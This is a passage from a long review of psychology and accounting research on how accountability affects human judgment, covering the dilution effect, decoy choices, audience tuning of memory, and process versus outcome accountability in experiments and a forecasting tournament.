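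The opposing facts provide another check on whether accountability made people more discriminating. If it did, accountable students should have ignored irrelevant facts and responded more to opposing ones, making the difference between those two rows of the table larger for them than for the other students. The difference was smaller, at about 0.04 against 0.14 for the other students for Robert, and 0.20 against 1.30 for David. Some of this was unavoidable, because opposing facts brought everyone's predictions so close to the middle that they could hardly go further. But the accountable students also wrote almost equally complex impressions in the two cases, averaging 2.10 with irrelevant facts and 2.25 with opposing facts for Robert, and 2.10 with either for David.

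Still, accountable students could tell some facts from others, since supporting facts made their predictions more extreme and irrelevant ones made them more moderate. Their narrower failure was giving irrelevant facts any weight at all.

### How much complex thinking explains

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that complex thinking itself caused the extra dilution. Among students who had irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complex impressions did make more moderate predictions, and the correlation between complexity and extremity was −.46 in both tasks. Among students who had supporting facts, the correlation was weakly positive (.25 for Robert and .23 for David). Neither positive correlation is reliable by itself, but both differ reliably from the negative ones. This fits the idea that complex thinkers adjust their predictions more in whichever direction the evidence seems to point.

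But complexity accounted for only part of the effect of accountability. Among students given irrelevant facts, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction was −.36 for Robert and −.35 for David. After Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity, the correlations shrank to −.21 and −.23, around 60% of their original size. In another analysis, the extra dilution among accountable students remained statistically significant for Robert after the adjustment but just missed significance for David. Tetlock and Boettger described the support for their explanation as moderate at most.

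Unaccountable students also diluted their predictions, but among them dilution had no clear connection with the complexity of their impressions, so ordinary dilution must have some other cause. Because the researchers measured complexity without controlling it, they couldn't rule out that something else produced both the complex impressions and the moderate predictions. A determination to use everything on the page would produce both, which is close to what the effort view proposes.

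### Were they making a mistake?

Tetlock and Boettger raised a serious objection to their own interpretation. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that in ordinary conversation, people assume that what they hear is relevant. A student could therefore reasonably suppose that the researchers had a reason for mentioning Robert's tennis. Accountability may have strengthened this assumption, because the students expected to discuss their use of the information with the people who had supplied it.

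If this is right, dilution partly results from how psychologists run experiments, and accountable people outside them may not show it. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to vanish if the extra facts were absurd enough, such as facts about methane storms on Jupiter.

Later findings conflict. Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), found no dilution when they gave people reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support, if any, for the conversational explanation. *The dilution effect*, a set of studies that used witness testimony in a legal setting, minimised conversational cues and still found dilution.

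*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three earlier experiments with 259 people. Explicitly telling people to distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when people removed the irrelevant facts before making their judgment. So a reviewer may need the irrelevant parts of a file removed, even if they already know which parts those are.

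Dilution is well established. *The Moral Dilution Effect*, for example, found it in judgments of good and bad people across four studies with 2,535 participants. There is much less evidence that accountability makes dilution worse.

### Biases that effort can and cannot fix

In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), the accounting researcher Jane Kennedy distinguished two kinds of bias to explain when extra effort should help. Strategic biases arise because people trade effort against other goals, such as accuracy, speed or a judgment they can justify. Accountability makes effort more worthwhile, so it should reduce these biases. Data-related biases arise from how people use their knowledge or the information they have. Accountability is unlikely to reduce these, because it doesn't change people's knowledge, their memory or the evidence.

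Kennedy tested business students and professional auditors for one strategic bias, recency, and one data-related bias, the curse of knowledge. Recency is giving too much weight to the evidence seen last. The curse of knowledge is being unable to set aside something you know when you judge how matters would look to someone who doesn't know it. For instance, an auditor who knows that a company went bankrupt may think anyone should have seen it coming. Accountability eliminated recency among the business students but did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group. Kennedy studied the curse of knowledge again in a 1995 paper.

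Kennedy made these predictions in advance, which makes them more convincing. Otherwise, one could easily call a bias strategic just because accountability had reduced it. But Kennedy tested only one bias of each kind, and the two differ in other ways too. We also learn little about strategic biases from the auditors, since they showed no recency to begin with. Kennedy suspected that they had brought careful habits from a job that constantly requires them to justify their judgments.

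Dilution seems to belong with the data-related biases, because it comes from giving facts the wrong weight. Kennedy's division then explains why accountability doesn't cure dilution, but not why it would make it worse. Explaining that also requires the idea that people can apply effort to the wrong material.

If data-related biases come from the information, changing the information should work better than motivating the judge. Kemmelmeier's removal of irrelevant facts is one example. In another, *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) asked some auditors to think about fraud as numbers of cases instead of probabilities, for example ten clients in a thousand instead of 1%. This reduced dilution, especially when the irrelevant facts made the client look good, but did not eliminate it.

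Two studies outside auditing also cast doubt on whether having to justify a judgment makes it more accurate. In Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, 112 people made clinical predictions. Accountability made their confidence better calibrated under some conditions but was unrelated to accuracy. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) taught people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some participants had to explain randomly chosen estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. Their estimates were neither more nor less accurate than other participants', though they were less confident when they had to explain themselves.

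Hoffmann and colleagues also paid participants for accurate estimates, which may partly explain their result. If accountability works by getting people to try harder, it may add little when they are already trying harder for money.

### Auditors and irrelevant facts

Auditors are a good test of this view because they collect evidence for several purposes at once, and much of what they read about a client has no bearing on whether its accounts are honest. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, gives the examples of which paid holidays a company offers and whether its finance chief is a man or a woman. Neither should affect an estimate of fraud, but auditors seem to compare a client with their mental picture of a fraudulent company, and any detail that doesn't match the picture makes fraud seem less likely.

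The accounting researcher Karl Hackenbrack demonstrated dilution among auditors in 1992. Two studies in 1997 tested whether accountability made it worse. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) describes both in detail.

In the first, *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments* (1997), Hoffman and Patton had auditors estimate the risk of fraud in six cases. They promised some auditors anonymity and told others they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors. Both groups gave lower estimates when a case contained irrelevant information, and accountability did not reliably change the size of this drop. But the accountable auditors gave higher estimates of fraud than the anonymous ones.

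The accountable auditors seem to resemble the reviewer who objects more readily without a higher d-prime. They were more suspicious, but irrelevant details distracted them just as much. Those details had lowered the estimates, so the added suspicion may have been useful, but only because one error offset another. The result also shows that the cautious answer isn't always in the middle of the scale, since missing a fraud is usually worse for an auditor than suspecting one that isn't there.

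In the second study, *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing* (Glover, 1997), auditors judged the risk, in each of eight short cases, that a company had misstated what its customers owed it. They then judged one long case that repeated the relevant facts from one of the short ones and added irrelevant material. Glover expected accountability to increase dilution and time pressure to reduce it. Time pressure did reduce it, but accountability made no significant difference.

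The result for time pressure fits the effort view well. Glover thought that auditors in a hurry filtered out irrelevant information. If having less time to think reduces dilution, some of the harm presumably comes from thinking about irrelevant facts.

Neither study reproduced the extra dilution that Tetlock and Boettger found. If Kennedy is right about auditors' habits, a promise of anonymity may not make them feel unaccountable, so the accountable and anonymous groups would have differed less than they did among students. Another possible reason is that each auditor judged cases both with and without irrelevant material, and may have tried to be consistent when assessing the same facts again, whereas each student saw only one version. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked, or peculiar to students guessing about strangers.

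Later work complicates this view. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability affected how often and how strongly internal auditors showed dilution. The level of the person they reported to made no significant difference.

Experience may give people the discernment that accountability does not. In 1999 the accounting researcher Sandra Shelton asked auditors whether a company was likely to stay in business. According to Perry, irrelevant information shifted the judgments of less experienced auditors but did not significantly change those of managers and partners.

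A checklist, by contrast, made auditors more susceptible to irrelevant facts. Wood gave 140 auditors with about three years' experience a case about a textbook publisher, and gave some of them a list of warning signs of fraud. Irrelevant facts lowered fraud estimates more among those who used the list than among the others. Wood's explanation is that the list encouraged auditors to match the client against a typical fraud, so that every harmless detail counted as a mismatch. Firms introduce such lists to make reviews more thorough, but this one seems to have had the same drawback as accountability had for Tetlock and Boettger's students.

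### How far this limits the first view

Tetlock and Boettger argued that whether accountability is good for judgment depends on the task, because complex thinking helps in some settings and harms in others. They did not think they had refuted the earlier work. Lerner and Tetlock later built this dependence on the task into their framework.

This reply is persuasive up to a point. In the personality task, a person's answers to one set of questions are a reasonable guide to their answers to the next. Accountable people can do well at it without being better at recognising useless evidence, so their success there is compatible with their failure with Robert. By the same reasoning, more effort should help someone reviewing a contract in which any clause might matter, but it could mislead someone reading job applications full of irrelevant details about hobbies.

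But people who anticipate a critic's objections should sometimes catch themselves relying on a bad reason. With Robert and David, accountable people mostly seem to have found more reasons, good and bad. So even if the reply is right, "preemptive self-criticism" may be too generous a term for what many of them do, at least when nobody has told them that some of the evidence is worthless.

None of this refutes the first view's claim about conformity, because Tetlock and Boettger never told anyone what the interviewers thought of Robert or David. They compared accountable students with anonymous ones, so their results can't show whether people who knew the audience's opinion would have done better or worse. Someone who knew that the interviewer thought Robert was brilliant might have ignored the tennis and still given a poor prediction.

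## The view that people look for the answer that is easiest to defend

People who expect to justify a judgment may care less about being right than about being able to defend their answer. Psychologists call people's attempts to control how others see them impression management, and on this view accountability mostly gives people a reason to do more of it. They get better at defending their judgments, but the judgments themselves improve only if the right answer is also the easiest to defend.

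This view differs from Tetlock's on what people do when they don't know what their audience thinks. Suppose a journal referee has no idea whether the editor likes a paper. Tetlock would expect her to look for weaknesses in her own report. Someone who holds the defence view would expect her to recommend "major revisions", because neither an admirer nor a critic of the paper could call that verdict absurd. Not knowing the editor's opinion has changed which answer is safest, but it may not have made her think harder about the paper.

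### Safe choices

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson (1989) studied shoppers who can't easily tell which product they prefer. He argued that they choose the product supported by the best reasons, and that some reasons are especially useful when other people will evaluate the choice.

One such reason is that a product is in the middle of the range. Imagine three products at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line, and an evaluator whose ideal product could be anywhere between 0 and 10. The furthest that a product at position x can be from the ideal is:

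largest possible error = the larger of x and 10 − x

This is 10 for the products at either end and 5 for the one in the middle. Simonson therefore called the middle option the safest when the evaluators' preferences are unknown. Someone who knows that the evaluator's ideal is 10 can choose 10.

A decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals, can give people another useful reason for a choice. Simonson offered students a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer with a rating of 75. Some students also saw a $3.10 beer with a rating of 75. The third beer gives people an argument for the $2.80 one, which has the same rating and costs less, and that argument works whatever the audience's taste in beer.

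In the main experiment, 372 students made 12 such choices. Simonson promised some of them total confidentiality. He had others print their names and told them that a booklet would list everyone's choices, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify their own.

Decoys had a larger effect on the accountable students. Among students promised confidentiality, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% when a different decoy favoured the cheaper beer. Among accountable students, the figures were 87% and 53%. Simonson also fitted a statistical model to the choices between beers and between cars. For two products that a student should like equally, the model implies that the odds of choosing the one favoured by a decoy are about 3.2 to 1 if the choice is confidential and about 5 to 1 if the student is accountable.

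There is no correct choice of beer, but a preference between two beers shouldn't depend on a third that nobody has reason to buy. So accountability made these students less consistent by making them rely more on an argument that sounds good. Some of them may also have wanted to look discerning. Accountable students chose the more expensive beer 20 percentage points more often than the others did when the decoy favoured it, but the difference was only 2 points when the decoy favoured the cheaper beer.

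The evidence that accountable people retreat to the middle is weaker. Students in general liked middle options: 48% chose a calculator with 16 functions when it was in the middle of the range, but only 26% did when it had the fewest functions of the three. Accountability strengthened this preference in a pilot study with 147 students, but added an average of only 2.6 percentage points in the main experiment. The small effect in the main experiment fits the 1989 experiment on policy questions, where students facing a stranger barely changed their average position, and Tetlock and Boettger's finding that general caution could not explain the extra dilution.

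The accountable students were more susceptible to decoys, so a weak manipulation probably doesn't explain the weak result, even though they rated their chance of having to justify their choices at only 4.2 out of 10. Perhaps a middle option is harder to defend than it looks, because it isn't the best at anything. Simonson had noticed this problem but expected the option's safety to outweigh it.

Simonson found that people who chose middle options, or options with a helpful decoy, tended to go through more elaborate and difficult decisions, so the results don't show that defensible choices are lazy. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* points out that explanations of this kind assume the chooser is roughly indifferent between the main options or finds them hard to compare. One therefore shouldn't expect the same behaviour whenever people are accountable. For example, a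 referee who has found a fatal error in a proof doesn't need to consider which verdict is easiest to defend, because the error already settles the decision.

### Audiences that disagree

The safest answer is harder to find when a person is accountable to two audiences with opposite views. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) found that people in this position evade the question, delay, or look for a compromise. A safe answer is easier to find in a group where most members agree. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, describes group members who go to great lengths to reduce their accountability, for instance by moving towards the majority whatever they thought at first.

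Compromise is the hardest of these responses to interpret. If a committee wants a £2 million bypass and residents want to spend nothing, a council officer could propose £1 million without thinking. She could also compromise by working out which parts of the scheme the residents object to and redesigning those, which would take some self-criticism.

In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied people who answer to different audiences within the same organisation. The participants were staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about advertisements. They first judged 12 ads privately, then saw research data on them and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown estimated how much weight each person gave to the two sources, in effect fitting an equation like this one:

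prediction = constant + a × own judgment + b × research result

When they were accountable, account managers and researchers gave the research more weight (a larger b), while creative staff gave it less. Brown attributes this to each group leaning towards the method its superiors and colleagues respect. Account and research departments tend to favour numbers and analysis, while creative departments favour empathy and personal judgment.

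If accountability only made people work harder, it probably would not push these groups in opposite directions. But the staff were not randomly assigned to their departments. Creative staff may sincerely distrust market research, and accountability may lead people to rely on whatever they trust most. The creative staff might also have been defending their earlier judgments of the ads, although the account managers had also judged the ads beforehand and still moved towards the research.

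Accountability also had a good effect. Accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to consumers' reactions. The students who predicted Robert's grades showed much less of this discernment. But accountability also made the agency staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. One would expect this of people who had built a good case for themselves. In the personality task, by contrast, Tetlock and Kim found that accountability made confidence better calibrated.

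### Whether speech changes thought

Lerner and Tetlock asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. The effect of timing suggests that it changes how they think, at least sometimes. A late warning gives people as much reason to make a good impression as an early one, but it didn't reduce their biases.

The confidential notes from the 1989 experiment are weaker evidence than they seem. The students weren't writing to impress their partner, but they might have written down the other side's points to prepare to win an argument.

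Even if people begin by changing only what they say, what they think may change too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the "saying-is-believing" effect, in which people who adapt a description to please a listener later remember the facts in a way that fits the description. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (2005), Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll investigated when this happens.

In the first experiment, 65 students at the University of Cologne read about a man called Michael, whose behaviour was ambiguous (it could seem adventurous or reckless, for example). They had to describe him, without using his name, to another volunteer called Armin, who would try to pick him out from a group. The experimenter casually mentioned to some students that Armin liked Michael, and to others that he disliked him. Two coders then scored the descriptions from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely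 positive). The descriptions averaged 1.00 when students had heard that Armin liked Michael and −0.86 when they had heard that he disliked him.

Ten minutes later, the students heard whether Armin had identified Michael from their description. They then wrote down the original text as exactly as they could. In two further experiments, with 66 and 127 students, Armin was either a student at the same university or a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school. The table shows how much more positive the students' recollections were when Armin liked Michael than when he didn't.

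| Experiment | Armin | What students heard | Difference in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student volunteer | He identified Michael | 1.47 |
| 1 | Student volunteer | He failed | 0.16 |
| 2 | Fellow student | Nothing | 1.73 |
| 2 | Trainee hairdresser | Nothing | 0.46 |
| 3 | Fellow student | He identified Michael | 1.94 |
| 3 | Fellow student | He failed | 0.11 |
| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | He identified Michael | 0.85 |
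| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | He failed | 0.03 |

The differences of 1.47, 1.73 and 1.94 are statistically reliable, and 0.85 falls just short. The rest are too small to distinguish from zero. Students also adapted their descriptions for the hairdresser, but their memories mostly didn't shift to match. They heard about Armin's success or failure only after they had finished writing, so the writing alone can't explain why some memories shifted and others didn't.

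Echterhoff and colleagues think the difference depends on whether people feel they have reached a shared view of the facts with someone whose judgment they trust. In the third experiment, the tone of the description and the tone of the memory correlated at .44 among students who trusted Armin's judgment of other people relatively highly, and at .01 among those who trusted it less. The students' mood did not explain the results. In the second experiment, the test of whether trust explained the difference between student and hairdresser just missed significance.

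None of these students had to justify anything, so the experiments are about communication and only indirectly about accountability. They also measured the tone of people's memories rather than their final judgments. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who writes a kind report because a respected boss likes the work may later remember it as better than it was. If he does not respect the boss, he may write the same report and keep his own opinion.

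This complicates Tetlock's advice that accountability makes people self-critical only if they respect the audience. Respect may also deepen conformity when people know the audience's opinion. An unknown audience should avoid this problem because people don't know which opinion to match, though they might guess. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test this, because they told all their students what Armin thought.

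### People who are trying to be accurate

An experiment by the psychologists Andrew Quinn and Barry Schlenker suggests that whether people agree with an audience whose opinion they know depends on what they are trying to achieve. If they only wanted an easy defence, they should always agree. The Innovation Show describes the experiment, drawing on Elliot Aronson's book *The Social Animal*.

Quinn and Schlenker first led some participants to focus on being accurate and others on getting along with people. Everyone then worked on a business decision and learned that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Only some expected to explain their own decision to this person. Those who focused on accuracy and expected to explain themselves were the most independent and made the best decisions.

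This is a retelling of a textbook summary, so it is better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size. The direction still matters, because these people knew exactly what their audience thought, and having to face that audience made them less likely to go along with it. The students in Tetlock's 1989 experiment shifted towards the views of a known audience, but nobody had encouraged them to be accurate, and their questions had no agreed answer.

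The result depended on both accountability and a focus on accuracy, so The Innovation Show goes too far when it concludes that most people go along with others unless they will be held accountable for a foolish decision. Someone who mainly wants to get along has little reason to become more independent just because a meeting is coming up.

All this is consistent with the defence view. If one solution is demonstrably better, it is also the easiest to defend to someone who will listen to reasons, and participants who expect to explain a disagreement need reasons to give. So the experiment refutes the idea that people always say what the audience wants to hear, but not the idea that they look for a position they can defend.

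The same behaviour can have several motives. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* shows that psychologists still disagree about why participants in Solomon Asch's famous experiments went along with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. Some think they were obeying what they took to be the experimenter's authority, while others think they were looking for consensus.

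### Telling self-criticism from a good defence

The reasons people give afterwards are a poor guide to what they were doing. In *I couldn't have known*, Markman and Tetlock (2000) asked people to make an investment that turned out badly or well because of events nobody could have foreseen. Accountable participants were especially likely to deny responsibility on the grounds that they couldn't have known, which was a convenient excuse but also true.

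Private measures help a little more. Researchers can promise confidentiality, as in the 1989 experiment, or use a "bogus pipeline", a procedure that convinces participants that researchers can detect dishonest answers. *When to reveal what you feel* used this procedure to compare the emotions people felt with those they expressed to different audiences. A similar procedure could show whether accountable reviewers privately believe their verdicts, but not whether the verdicts are good, because people can sincerely believe an answer they adopted for convenience.

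A more direct test compares judgments with a known right answer. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students watch videos of four imaginary subordinates at work and rate their performance. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate. But among students who were told that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, those who had to justify their ratings gave more favourable ones than those who didn't.

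The accuracy result is good evidence that accountability can improve people's judgments as well as how they defend them. The other result suggests that accountability also makes people more responsive to a hint about what the experimenter wants. The students may have taken the hint as honest information about the subordinates, but that alone doesn't explain why accountable students responded to it more strongly.

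Accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations if the right answer is also the easiest to defend, as it probably was in the video task. Researchers need cases where the right answer differs from the easiest one to defend. For example, a reviewer might see one program that works perfectly but breaks a well-known style rule, and another that follows every rule but has a subtle fault. A reviewer looking for an easy defence would object to the first and pass the second.

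Asking people again after the audience has gone would reveal Tetlock's "elastic-band shifts". But a judgment that persists doesn't necessarily come from self-criticism. Echterhoff and colleagues recall a classic experiment by Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved, though the light was still. People who made their estimates together soon converged on a common figure and kept to it when later estimating alone.

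A convincing experiment would therefore combine these methods. Researchers would give reviewers cases where the answer that is easiest to defend is wrong, tell only some of them what the audience thinks, and collect their verdicts. They would then cancel the interview and ask for the verdicts again in confidence. Reviewers who had criticised their own reasoning should be more accurate than unaccountable reviewers both times. Those who had only prepared a defence should do no better than unaccountable reviewers on these cases, and some might change their verdicts once the interview was cancelled.

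## The view that what people must justify matters more than who is listening

A council officer who recommends a new bypass may have to explain to a committee how she weighed the evidence, which is process accountability. Or the committee may ignore her reasoning and judge her five years later on whether traffic in the town has fallen, which is outcome accountability. According to the fourth view, which kind she faces affects her judgment more than whether she knows what the committee thinks of the road. People who hold this view disagree about which kind is better.

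### The case for judging the method

Nobody fully controls results. If the town's largest employer closes, traffic will fall even if the officer reasoned badly. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that advocates of process accountability consider it unfair and inefficient to reward luck, and would rather judge people on what they can control.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates provided some of the early evidence in 1996, when they asked people to estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those who had to justify their method gave better-calibrated estimates than those judged on accuracy. The researchers suggested that outcome accountability causes stress and offers no guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

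In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga (2021) describes weaknesses in the experiment. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates promised money only to the five most accurate people in the outcome group, which may have encouraged risky guesses. They also excluded a fairly large number of people from that group for failing a check question. Sluga found no similar advantage in calibration, although his participants were accountable for their predictions and not directly for their confidence in them. The only study he knew of that had measured stress found about the same amount under both kinds of accountability.

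De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Their participants learned to predict a number from several cues, such as the popularity of a phone from its colour and shape. In the simpler tasks, each cue added its own amount to the answer:

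popularity = a + b × colour + c × shape

In the more complex ones, the effect of one cue depended on another:

popularity = a + b × colour + c × shape + d × (colour × shape)

Under the second equation, for example, red might make a round phone more popular and a square one less so. People who had to justify their method did better than those judged on results, but only in the simpler tasks. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability makes people better at working out a rule for each cue, which helps only if the cues' effects simply add together.

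When Sluga repeated the simpler task, process accountability again did better, but its advantage was about half as large and the statistical support was weaker. The difference in accuracy was especially small when some of the cues were useless, as one would expect if accountability makes people try harder without helping them tell which cues are useful.

Simonson and Staw's well-known 1992 result has fared worse. They found that process accountability made people less likely than outcome accountability did to put more money into a failing project. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, and records it as failed. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried again with a stronger manipulation, and found no difference either time. According to Sluga, Schulz-Hardt's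 group also found no effect of accountability in de Langhe and colleagues' task.

Some newer evidence supports the other side. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an experiment that tracked people's eye movements while they decided which projects to fund. Those accountable for their method made better decisions. But Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with imaginary bugs found no gain in accuracy, so even the basic benefit isn't dependable.

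### The case for judging the result

Advocates of outcome accountability worry that rules about method turn into box-ticking. A school, for example, can produce immaculate lesson plans while its pupils learn very little. Patil and colleagues describe employees who follow the accepted procedure, get a poor result, and then say they did everything by the book. Sceptics also fear "cosmetic compliance", where people only pretend to follow the procedure.

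A procedure may also be wrong for the task, and someone judged only on results is free to drop it. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people predict how well job applicants would perform. According to Sluga's summary, when a specific standard of good method didn't suit the task, people held to it did worse than people judged on results.

In one of Sluga's own experiments, people had to combine reliable historical information with feedback on whether their latest choices had been correct. Outcome accountability led to slightly better decisions than process accountability. Sluga had expected this where the best strategy was to rely on a single good cue, but it also happened where the best strategy was to weigh all the cues, which is where process accountability should have helped most. People accountable for their process showed no sign of having searched more thoroughly.

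Outcome accountability encourages its own kind of cheating. Teachers judged on test scores, for example, can tamper with the scores. Patil and colleagues report a study in which American managers considered how to respond to such cheating. Liberals tended to blame the system and wanted to judge teachers on their methods, while conservatives tended to blame the teachers and wanted stricter accountability for results. When the cheating involved company managers who faked progress on minority hiring, the two groups swapped positions. Which system people prefer seems to depend a good deal on whether they trust the people it applies to.

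### The forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gives people little chance to learn from results. Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer one during a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise a forecast until the question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

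Everyone took a 90-minute course in forecasting, which taught them, for instance, to ask how often similar events had happened before. Chance then decided how the researchers would judge them:

- **Outcome:** only the accuracy of their forecasts counted.
- **Process:** they received a score out of 100 for method. Half came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasons for usefulness and for good use of the course.
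- **Hybrid:** accuracy and method counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50–50 forecast scores 0.5, and a forecast that puts 100% on the wrong answer scores 2. Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each condition and scored the averages. For questions with two possible answers, the last column below shows the probability a forecaster would have to put on the right answer every time to get each score.

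| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The process group did reliably worse than the other two. The gap was much smaller among individual forecasters. Those accountable for process scored only 0.018 worse than those accountable for outcomes, a barely significant difference, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group.

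Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help more at first, while people were getting used to the task, and outcome accountability to help more later. Only the second half of this prediction held up. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on questions later in the season.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. Their second measure used the size of each gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square. On this measure, individuals in the process and outcome groups didn't differ reliably over the whole season. But when the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group's lead over both other groups grew steadily during the season. By Brier score, its lead over the hybrid group did not grow from early questions to late ones.

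The Brier score is a better guide than the plain measure, which favours exaggeration. Lower scores are better on both. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.375 if they say so and 0.5 if they claim to be certain. On the plain measure, they can expect 0.75 if they say 75% and 0.5 if they claim certainty. Some of the outcome group's growing lead on the plain measure may therefore come from bolder forecasts.

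A separate comparison suggests that being accountable at all improved forecasts more than the choice between kinds of accountability did. Forecasters with no accountability scored worse (0.411) than a similar group accountable for results (0.282). But the unaccountable group also received no training or feedback, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its members were randomly assigned. The lack of feedback might explain the gap, but the lack of training probably doesn't, since untrained forecasters in the main tournament who were accountable for results scored 0.269, as good as the trained ones.

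That last figure also complicates the main comparison. If the course made no difference to the outcome group's average forecast, the process group may have spent the season being held accountable for following guidelines that did little to improve accuracy that year. Chang and colleagues reply that the training had improved accuracy in earlier years, and that forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in every condition. They accept that they tested only one version of each system. The two groups also received different feedback. The outcome group saw accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how each question had turned out but got detailed accuracy scores only at the end.

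The process group did have one advantage, because having to justify their method made them more persuasive. When other forecasters read the group's written reasons, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group's reasons and 8.2% for the outcome group's. These changes usually made the readers more accurate, by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. This fits the view that accountable people get better at defending their judgments, although their readers still gained from being persuaded more often.

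### Pooling nine experiments

In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no reliable overall difference between outcome and process accountability. The difference was −0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), with negative numbers favouring outcome accountability.

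Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability did better in the six complex tasks (−0.48), and process accountability did better in the three simple ones (0.96). They suggest that explaining one's method takes mental resources that people can spare on a simple task but not on a complex one. The pattern partly resembles de Langhe and colleagues' result, though in de Langhe's complex tasks process accountability merely stopped helping.

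The experiments disagree with one another so much that these averages mean less than they seem to. The usual measure of disagreement is I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain. It comes from a statistic called Q and the number of experiments minus one:

I² = (Q − 8) / Q = (180 − 8) / 180 ≈ 96%

This figure stayed high when the tasks were divided by complexity, at 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones. It should have fallen sharply if complexity were the main reason for the disagreement. The published confidence intervals also look too narrow for results this scattered. A rough correction would make the interval for complex tasks about three and a half times as wide, running from about −1.0 to just above zero. The advantage of process accountability on simple tasks would remain after a similar correction, but it is based on three experiments.

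The difference between simple and complex tasks is also small. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task on three scales, for a possible total of 9. A total of 1 counted as simple and a total of 2 as complex.

The table of experiments also contains mistakes. It reverses the sizes of the tournament groups who worked alone, 207 and 215. It then gives the same numbers for the second trial of a computer simulation by Davis and colleagues, whose first trial had groups of 44 and 46. Another row lists 80 people accountable for outcomes and nobody accountable for process. The rows add up to 1,362 people, but the article reports 1,080.

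If the wrong numbers went into the calculation, the second Davis trial had more than four times its proper weight, and together with the tournament it supplied three-quarters of the people in the complex group. The published interval for complex tasks is about as wide as the smaller, more plausible number would produce, so the error may be only in the table. Even if it is, the analysis treats the two Davis entries as separate experiments, though they appear to be the same people doing one task twice. The analysis also leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who had not published the figures it needed.

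The idea that outcome accountability suits complex tasks is therefore best treated as a reasonable hypothesis. In his own experiments, Sluga found small, variable differences that favoured outcome accountability as often as process accountability, and he saw no grounds for a strong preference. He also suspects that studies finding a clear difference are more likely to be published.

### Known standards and unknown opinions

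Studies comparing process and outcome accountability have often compared unknown and known standards too. Patil and colleagues point out that in most laboratory studies, people accountable for their method did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, whereas people accountable for outcomes usually knew the standard they would be judged by, such as a statistical model or an expert's answer. Some of the benefit that researchers credited to process accountability may therefore have come from facing an unknown audience.

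Employers usually announce their standards, so people can conform to those standards even when they don't know the employer's opinion. An editor who tells referees that good reports discuss sample size will get reports that discuss sample size, even from referees who have no idea whether she likes the paper. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions don't remove this problem, because they require only that the audience's views be unknown and that it be interested in how people reach their judgments.

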